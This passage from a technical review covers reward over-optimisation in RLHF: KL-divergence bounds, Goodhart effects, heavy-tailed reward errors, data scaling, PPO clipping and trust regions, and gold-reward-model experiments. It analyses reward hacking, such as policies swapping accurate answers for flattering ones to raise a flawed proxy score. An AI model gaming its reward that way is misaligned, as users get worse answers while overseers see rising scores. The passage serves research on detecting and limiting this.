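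$$\text{true gain} \le \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, which gives

$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound of this form for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. A policy 2 nats from the reference can gain at most two standard deviations of reward ($2\sigma$), and a policy 8 nats away can gain at most $4\sigma$, so doubling the possible gain takes four times the distance. Best-of-100 moves the policy about 3.6 nats, where the limit is $2.7\sigma$. With a perfect reward model, it would gain $2.5\sigma$, close to that limit.

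Independent Gaussian noise multiplies the best achievable gain by the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. When the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 and the gain is at most $0.71\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This limit still rises with every extra nat, so noise of this kind creates no point at which the policy should stop moving.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the bound with an exact value for any reward distribution. The largest possible gain is $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between $\pi^*$ and the reference, one in each direction. They estimated this limit from the reference policy's responses on a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every distance from the reference, while the training methods PPO, GRPO and DPO fell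 well short.

A training run may gain much less reward at a given KL divergence than the theory allows. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without improving anything, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. The KL divergence that is safe for one training method is therefore weak evidence of what is safe for another.

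### When more optimisation lowers the true reward

An error of size $Z$ multiplies a response's weight in the optimal policy by $e^{Z/\beta}$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the harm from a flawed reward grows exponentially as errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker. This describes how strongly the policy favours one overrated response, but it overstates the harm from noise in general. If the error is independent of the true reward and has light tails, their formula gives no loss at a fixed $\beta$, because the errors promote good and bad responses alike. The policy reaches the same average quality as it would with a perfect reward model, but it moves further to get there, twice as many nats when the error and the true reward have equal variance.

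For true reward to fall after an initial rise, the relationship between score and quality has to change as the policy moves. A small systematic error can be enough. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give an accurate answer, a flattering answer or a useless one:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

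The average true reward starts at 0.53. Early optimisation mostly removes the useless answer, and at $\beta = 0.25$ the true reward reaches 0.75, with the policy 0.37 nats from the reference. After that, the policy can raise its score much further only by replacing accurate answers with flattering ones, so the true reward falls towards 0.6 as the distance approaches 1.1 nats. If the flattering answer had a true reward of only 0.3, the policy would end up worse than it began.

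*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why optimising a proxy reward can eventually reduce the true reward. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and a reward as a direction. If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy also improves the true reward for as long as the policy can move freely. Eventually some frequencies reach zero and can't fall further. The policy then has to move along the boundary of the possible policies, in a new direction that may reduce the true reward.

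This can happen even when raters are unbiased. If none of the answers in the training comparisons is very long, the longer one might always be better. A reward model could then learn that length is good and give high scores to answers far longer than any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall in their experiments came from errors of this kind, which grow as the policy leaves the training data.

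A reward model's errors can mislead optimisation even if they average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where true reward has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 4 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of the mean, and scores all others perfectly. Very high scores then come mostly from ordinary responses with lucky errors. About one response in 800 is an ordinary one that scores above 6, while only one in a billion has a true reward above 6.

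If we accept only responses that score above 1, their average true reward is about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average to about 0.32. Kwa and colleagues state that the average goes to 0 as the threshold rises without limit, but in this example it actually goes to 1, because the highest scores go disproportionately to the best of the ordinary responses. Their main point still holds, that light-tailed, unbiased errors can spoil optimisation if their size depends on quality.

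### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy, and therefore an arbitrarily small KL penalty.

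Suppose a response from the original policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000, and these responses average 1,500. If a new policy produced them 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by about 15, while its KL divergence from the original policy would be only 0.15 nats. Producing responses that score above a million once in 100,000 times would raise the average by the same 15, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the reward were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

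If the extreme scores are errors, nearly all of the policy's responses are only as good as before, so its true reward is about the same as the reference policy's despite the huge proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because $Z_\beta$ is infinite however strong the penalty is.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A policy-gradient method learns only from the responses it samples, and it would hardly ever sample one that occurs once in a billion times. Developers can also rule the problem out by capping the reward, though a cap may introduce other errors.

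Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light ones. The larger model's scores were roughly Gaussian on text written by a chat model, but harder to classify on random strings of tokens. They also used an automated search to find token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats and raise its average reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it may have missed more extreme ones, but heavy tails don't seem to be the usual cause of over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think that a dependence between error and quality better explains the falls that Gao and colleagues measured.

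Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately distorted a small reward model's scores by raising them to powers as high as ten while keeping the sign. This preserved the ranking but greatly exaggerated the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores, using a stronger reward model to stand in for the true reward. Under a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed.

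Zhang and colleagues found that penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL, gave steadier results at higher orders, which penalise large increases in probability more. But because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises and they kept the same coefficient, the higher-order penalties were also stricter overall, which may explain some of the improvement.

### How the amount of data limits the useful distance

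The bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ takes no account of how many comparisons trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add this. In their model, every possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses suitable. Raters compare $M$ pairs, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt to come. A policy that uses those comparisons and stays within $K$ nats of the reference then satisfies

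$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The term in $K$ is the limit derived above, and the term in $M$ comes from counting the responses that were compared. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $N$ Gaussian draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above their mean, so the gain grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

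For large $M$, a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of roughly $\sqrt{2}$ of this ceiling by choosing about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair, which reveals their full ranking. The policy can then pick the best of about $p\sqrt{2M}$ suitable responses.

Random errors in the labels do not change the limit on how good the responses can get. Aouad and colleagues show that, given enough comparisons, ranking responses by how often they are preferred still finds one close to the best.

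To see how slowly the ceiling rises, suppose that every response suits every prompt ($p = 1$) and a developer increases the data from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000:

| Comparisons | Useful distance, $\log(1+2M)$ | Ceiling on true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 nats | $4.2\sigma$ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | $5.2\sigma$ |

A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by about a quarter and adds 4.6 nats of useful distance. If only 1% of responses suited each prompt, the ceiling would start lower, at $2.9\sigma$, and the same increase in data would raise it by 45%.

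Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. They argue that a tighter limit misses improvements and a looser one risks over-optimisation. The theorem supports only the first claim, because the ceiling stays flat beyond the useful distance instead of falling. The reward model in their proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected score always equals its expected true reward. Such a model already discounts uncertain responses, which removes the optimiser's curse, and a fall would require a reward model that doesn't discount them.

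Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with simulated raters. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward and labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They used the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, either to pick the best of $n$ responses or to reweight the responses by $e^{r/\beta}$. They recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached at any value of $n$ or $\beta$.

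For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and clean labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. In the noisy condition, where labels came from the Bradley-Terry model and 33.6% of them differed from the clean ones, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still explained about 95–96% for the two proxies.

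The test is good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact law. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation in the first case, and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. With clean labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve was significantly better for the two larger proxies. Each fit had only ten data points and two free parameters, so the results don't confirm the predicted size of the gain.

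The theory also leaves out generalisation, which reward models need. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Taken literally, it predicts no gain on the 128 new prompts, because none of the candidate responses had appeared in a comparison. The fraction $p$ roughly represents generalisation, but Aouad and colleagues don't estimate it, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many nats a particular dataset supports.

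Other gaps make the result hard to apply to a real RLHF run. The theory assumes Gaussian rewards, but the true rewards for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined were skewed towards low values. Best-of-8,192 moves the policy only 8 nats, which is too short a distance to test whether the largest dataset supports 13 nats. The experiment involved no policy training and no human raters. The label errors were random by design, so the experiment doesn't cover preferences that raters share, such as a liking for longer answers.

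### Whether KL is the right distance

KL divergence charges little for making a very rare response common. Raising a response from one in a billion to 1% costs about 0.15 nats, as in the heavy-tailed example. Chi-squared divergence charges far more:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

By this measure the same change costs about 100,000. The version with once-in-100,000 responses, which was almost free under KL, costs about 100 million.

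Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to give a guarantee about the true reward that doesn't depend on the type of error. They assume only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ under the reference policy. Measure both in standard deviations and write the proxy as $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder. The remainder has variance $1-\rho^2$, and moving the policy can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward:

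$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The guarantee holds even if the errors are biased or depend on quality, but it is useful only while the term in brackets is positive. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.7$, improvement is guaranteed only if the proxy gain exceeds $0.71\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A developer can calculate the proxy gain and $\chi^2$, but estimating $\rho$ requires a separate measurement of the true reward.

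In practice, the choice between the two penalties mattered much less than having one. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37. Without a penalty, the score fell to 9.16. At the best setting for each penalty, the median across five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. Chi-squared may be somewhat better, but the difference of 0.13 is only about half the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27).

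The choice of what the distance compares also matters. RLHF normally compares the probabilities of responses, which is enough when the model answers only once. When a system acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can lead it into very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a KL penalty on actions left the policy slightly worse than its starting point (−73.4 against −72.6, in thousands). A chi-squared penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of situation and action improved the result to −47.6. They expect the same distinction to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

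### When to stop

Early stopping avoids having to choose a penalty, but requires a rule for when to end the run. Karwowski and colleagues derive one from their geometric picture, using an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Their rule stops training once the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below $\sin\theta$ times the size of the proxy reward. Past that point, the policy would do worse on at least one possible true reward consistent with the limit. In the example of the three answers, removing the useless answer raises the score quickly, but replacing accurate answers with flattering ones raises it slowly, and a slowdown like that triggers the rule.

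Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops training when the worst true reward that $\theta$ allows would start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept improving. If $\theta$ is set too small, the guarantee no longer holds. They suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward, but experts may share the biases of the raters whose labels trained the proxy.

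## Theory of step size: what trust regions and clipping guarantee

The case for limiting step size is older than RLHF and holds even if the reward is perfect. Policy-gradient training uses responses sampled from the current policy to estimate which changes would improve it. Those estimates become less reliable as the policy moves away from the version that generated the responses.

### Why a policy gradient is only valid nearby

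Suppose a response has two tokens, and the policy independently makes each one "please" with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for exactly one "please" and 0 for none or two, so the average reward is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Raising the probability would increase the average reward, because most responses contain no "please". The policy gradient gives a straight-line forecast in which each percentage point added to the probability adds 0.016 to the average reward.

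| New probability of "please" | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.44 | −0.18 |

This forecast uses exact averages, so it has no sampling noise. It fails because it evaluates each token as if the other token still came from the old policy, under which a second "please" was unlikely.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced TRPO, calls this kind of forecast a surrogate objective. It matches the true objective in value and slope at the current policy. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the average reward, but this match doesn't show how small the step has to be. A trust region is one way to set that limit.

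### Why reusing a batch fits its noise

In practice, developers also have to estimate the averages from a batch of responses. Generating responses is slow, so they often take several gradient steps on each batch. Suppose jokes make no difference to the reward, but in one batch the responses with jokes happened to answer easier prompts. Ten updates on that batch would all make jokes more common. If each update used a new batch instead, jokes would look good in some batches and bad in others, so the net change after ten updates would typically be only about three times ($\sqrt{10}$) the size of a single update.

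*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, warns that taking several steps on the plain policy-gradient objective is "not well-justified" and often leads to destructively large updates. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) explains that if nothing restrains the policy, the one with the best estimated reward puts as much probability as it can on the single best response in the batch, so the estimate depends on one sample.

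Weighting each response by its new probability divided by its old one corrects exactly for the change in policy, but it adds variance. Metelli and colleagues use a standard result that $N$ reweighted responses are worth about $N/(1+\chi^2)$ responses sampled from the new policy, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old. If the probability ratios of the tokens in a 200-token response vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 1,000 old responses are worth about 137 new ones, and if the standard deviation is 0.2, they are worth less than one.

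Metelli and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's average reward is no lower than the reweighted estimate minus

$$\xi\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)(1+\chi^2)}{\delta N}}$$

where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. With 1,000 responses, $\xi = 1$ and 95% confidence, this allowance for bad luck is 0.14 if the policy hasn't moved. It rises to 0.37 in the first of the two cases above and to 7 in the second, where the estimate is worthless. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the theorem applies to a policy chosen without looking at the batch, and training chooses one that looks good on it.

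TRPO and PPO avoid most of this variance by weighting each token by its own ratio alone, but this leaves them subject to the kind of forecast error in the "please" example.

### The improvement bound for language models

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on that forecast error for models that write a response of limited length and get one reward at the end. They measure change by total variation,

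$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. For an old policy $\mu$ and a new policy $\pi$, the change in average reward $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L - 2\xi T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

Here $L$ is the surrogate's predicted gain, $T$ is the maximum length in tokens, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context.

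In the "please" example, $T = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, so the bound subtracts $4D_{\max}^2$. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a forecast gain of 0.16 and a guaranteed gain of 0.12. The true gain is 0.14, so the bound is quite informative for two tokens.

The factor $T(T-1)$ arises because changing one token alters the context of every later token, so the number of interactions grows with the square of the length. At $T = 500$ and $\xi = 1$, the bound subtracts a penalty of $499{,}000\,D_{\max}^2$. If the policy moves 1% of the probability in its most-changed context, the penalty is 49.9, although the average reward cannot change by more than 2.

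The surrogate gain can't exceed $2\xi T D_{\max}$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only when $D_{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For 500 tokens, this limit is 0.2% of the probability. It has to hold in every possible context, including those the policy hardly ever reaches, so no batch of samples can confirm that it does.

The guarantee weakens as responses get longer. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) gives an example with 4,096 tokens, a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token and a maximum reward of 1. The classical bound allows an error of 1,677. The paper derives several tighter bounds, but the best of them still allows an error of 8.2.

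Schulman and colleagues noted that the penalty recommended by the theory would make TRPO's steps very small, so they replaced it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence. They applied the limit to the average over contexts because enforcing it in every context was impractical. The theory therefore motivates the method, but researchers choose the step size by experiment.

Qi and colleagues also give a second form of their bound, which they recommend for long responses:

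$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L - 4\xi \bar{D}, \qquad \bar{D} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\mu(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

They call $\bar{D}$ the average divergence, but it is a sum over the tokens of a response, averaged over responses. A uniform change of 1% per token over 500 tokens gives $\bar{D} = 5$, so the bound subtracts 20 instead of 49.9. $\bar{D}$ also depends only on contexts that the old policy reaches, which developers can sample.

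However, this form can never guarantee an improvement. The surrogate gain is at most $2\xi\bar{D}$, which is half of what the bound subtracts, so the right-hand side is never positive. The bound still limits how much an update can worsen the policy, which is useful because policies in reinforcement learning sometimes collapse after a bad update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) similarly bounds the worst-case loss for the practical version of TRPO, with a limit that depends on the size of the trust region.

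The theory also implies that a uniform limit on every token suits text poorly, because the first token of a 500-token response affects 499 others while the last affects none. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes stricter limits early in a response and a cap on the drift accumulated so far.

### What clipping does, case by case

PPO replaced TRPO's explicit limit with clipping, which is much easier to implement. Let $w$ be a token's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

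$$\min\bigl(wA,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and the possible cases look like this:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Push on the token's probability |
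|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Up |
| +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Up |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | Down |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Down |

Clipping removes the push when a good token has already become more than 20% likelier or a bad token more than 20% less likely. In both cases, the smaller term is constant, so a slight change in the ratio doesn't affect the objective. If a token has moved the wrong way, such as a good token whose ratio has fallen to 0.7, the push remains and moves it back.

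The two middle cases show why clipping does nothing on the first update from fresh samples. Every ratio is then 1, so the clipped and unclipped terms are equal and have the same slope. This update is therefore the plain policy gradient, and only the learning rate and the optimiser's settings limit its size.

However, some ratios can differ from 1 before any update. Developers usually generate responses with fast inference software and compute gradients with separate training software, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Qi and colleagues show that this affects rare tokens most, because a tiny absolute difference in a small probability is a large relative one. Clipping then limits the effect of some of these numerical discrepancies but not others. For example, if the inference software gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the training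 software gives it 90%, the ratio is 900. If the advantage is negative, clipping doesn't limit the update, as in the last row of the table, and the token is pushed down at 900 times the normal strength. Li and colleagues warn about this case, although their paper swaps the two probabilities by mistake.

Clipping also doesn't keep ratios inside the range. It removes a token's contribution to the gradient once its ratio has left the range, but it doesn't pull the ratio back, and one large gradient step can move a ratio from 1.1 to well past 1.2. Because all tokens share the same parameters, updates that raise the probability of other tokens can move this token's ratio further out. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that this can happen and reports ratios above 4. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) concludes that the clipped objective doesn't define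 a formal trust region, because a policy can move arbitrarily far outside the range and fail to return.

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that clipping would limit total variation if the ratios did stay in range. But that limit would be too loose to guarantee improvement. Ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 allow a total variation of up to 0.1 in each context, and a guaranteed improvement over 500 tokens requires less than 0.002, so the theorem doesn't explain whatever stability clipping provides in practice.

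### Ratios and divergences measure different things

Total variation is half the average of $|w - 1|$ over tokens that the old policy would choose. Clipping looks at $|w-1|$ for the one token that appeared in the sample, which is a very noisy estimate of that average when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two changes:

| Token's probability | Ratio | Outside 0.8 to 1.2? | Probability moved | KL divergence |
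|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Yes | 0.0099 | 0.04 nats |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | No | 0.19 | 0.43 nats |

(The KL figures group all other tokens together.) Clipping stops the first change long before it is complete but does not limit the second, which moves 19 times as much probability. Qi and colleagues argue that clipping slows learning about rare tokens while allowing the changes most likely to destabilise training. Their replacement algorithm tests the estimated divergence instead of the ratio.

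Errors in the reward are one reason to restrain rare tokens. Reward models are least reliable on text unlike anything that raters saw, and such text is often rare in the policy's output at first. But clipping would only delay the change, since a token whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 in 26 batches.

### Which reward the guarantee covers

Qi and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. The bound holds for whichever reward training optimises, whether that is a game score, an ideal rater's considered judgement or the output of a badly flawed reward model. In RLHF, training optimises the proxy reward. A trust region can help the proxy reward rise reliably, but whether the true reward also rises depends on the reward model.

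The policy in the earlier example can give an accurate answer (true reward 1.0, proxy 0.9) or a flattering one (true reward 0.6, proxy 1.0). A flawless update that raises the proxy reward by 0.01 turns 10% of all responses from accurate to flattering, which lowers the true reward by 0.04. Every further proxy improvement guaranteed by the trust region makes more responses flattering and lowers the true reward again.

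The distinction mattered less in simulated robotics and Atari games, where trust regions were first used, because the reward there more or less defines the task. Lambert contrasts such rewards with RLHF's learned reward, a softer signal, and considers over-optimisation unavoidable for that reason.

The improvement bound doesn't cover sampling noise either. TRPO's proof assumes exact advantages, so its penalty doesn't account for the uncertainty of estimates from a batch, as Metelli and colleagues point out. Their own bound does account for it, and also gives a reason to stay close to the policy that generated the samples. Step limits therefore have a sound theoretical basis as protection against forecast error and sampling noise, but not against a wrong reward.

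In RLHF, a frozen reward model scores the responses, so its mistakes don't average out over many small updates. The usual argument for gradual updates fits training in which a person scores every response as the policy produces it. Raters' random mistakes could then count as sampling noise, because they would differ from batch to batch, and small steps would help to average them out.

### How small steps add up

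For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters, the KL divergence between the old and new policy is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. KL divergence therefore behaves like a squared distance, and its square root like a distance. How far many steps take the policy depends on whether they point the same way. For $n$ steps of $k$ nats each, random directions give about $nk$ nats in total, because the squared lengths add up and the cross terms cancel on average. Steps in a single direction give $n^2k$, because the lengths themselves add up.

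| Steps | Size of each step | Total, random directions | Total, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 nats | 0.1 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 nats | 0.01 nats | 10 nats |

Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a total distance of ten nats in their sentiment runs, so a hundred steps that each look negligible could cover all of it. In the second row, each step is a tenth as long and there are ten times as many, which reduces the random part of the movement tenfold and leaves the consistent part unchanged. Sampling noise belongs to the random part because it pushes the policy in a new direction with each batch. An error in a frozen reward model keeps pushing in much the same direction, and so does a real improvement, so smaller steps don't reduce the movement from either.

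The approximation holds only when the policies are fairly close, but RLHF seems to stay in that range for much of a run. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes an early Anthropic assistant, found that the proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, as the quadratic approximation predicts. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as expected if the updates mostly point in the same direction.

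Gao and colleagues also observed that PPO's restraint on each update, which indirectly slows the growth of the total divergence, appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty. They did not know why. Trust-region theory doesn't explain it either, since reaching the same policy more slowly would give the same true reward. One guess is that the restraint changes which policies training reaches.

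### Whether gradual change buys time to correct the reward

The best defence of small steps is that they give developers time to notice that the policy's responses are getting worse, collect labels on the new kinds of response, and refit the reward model before much harm is done. Refitting changes the reward error during the run, so the error stops accumulating in one direction.

Early RLHF research supports collecting new labels during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using comparisons between short video clips. In one test, they collected all the labels at the start instead of throughout training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence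 of events. The labels in this test came from the game's real score, so they contained no human error, but the reward model was trained only on early play and captured only part of what mattered later.

Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing optimisation into $k$ equal stages and refitting the reward model at each would raise the final true reward by $b\,d\log k$, where $d$ is the square root of the total KL divergence and $b$ measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gains. Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds about $0.69\,bd$. The estimate, which they did not test, assumes that $b$ stays constant and that the distances covered in the stages sum to $d$. By the same formula, refitting would not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from independent noise in the scores. New labels from the same raters would also repeat any bias that those raters share.

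In this formula, the benefit depends on how far the policy moves between refits, not on how many updates it takes to get there. A developer who takes large steps and refits the reward model after every nat gets the same benefit as one who takes tiny steps and refits at the same points, while tiny steps without refits bring no benefit. The Anthropic team did not need to continue from the previous policy. In each round it trained the best policy it could, collected comparisons on that policy's responses, and then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The reply is therefore mainly an argument for limiting how far a policy moves on any one version of the reward model. Small steps make that limit easier to keep, because a policy that moves slowly won't overshoot the point where the developers meant to stop.

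Refitting also means that the reward changes while the policy is learning. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the learned reward "may be non-stationary", so they preferred methods that are robust to changes in the reward and focused on policy-gradient methods. They preferred policy gradients in general, not small or bounded steps in particular. They used TRPO for the robots, but for Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method without a trust region. The changes they had in mind came from retraining the reward model during the run, not from raters changing their minds.

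In their only specific comment on trust regions, Christiano and colleagues warned that TRPO may explore too little when the reward is changing, because it relies on its trust region to keep the policy exploring. A policy that has settled into one way of behaving rarely tries the alternatives that a revised reward would favour, so it has few samples to learn from. To compensate, they increased TRPO's bonus for varied behaviour, the only setting they changed from its usual value.

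## Experiments with simulated raters: how true reward rises and falls

Theory explains why true reward can fall during training, but researchers need experiments to find out when it falls and how far. Using human raters is expensive because they would have to judge responses at many points in many training runs, and the differences are often small, so each point would need many comparisons. Many researchers therefore replace people with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model whose scores define the true reward. They use it to label pairs of responses, train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, and train a policy on the proxy's scores. They can then measure the true reward at any stage by running the gold model.

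### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues introduced this design. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they used to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. In most experiments, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n.

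The proxy reward kept rising, while true reward rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fit the true reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ sets how quickly true reward improves at first and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gains, with separate values for each method. Setting the slope to zero gives the position and height of each peak:

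| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| True reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top. At twice the KL divergence of the peak, best-of-n would keep 83% of its maximum gain and PPO 92%. At half the divergence, they would already have 91% and 95%. If the formulas are right, a developer who sets a distance limit wrong by a factor of two loses little of the gain, and loses less by stopping too early than by stopping too late.

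Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 responses, or 10 nats. The PPO formula is less well supported. They chose it by trying several formulas on their data, and it can't hold very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

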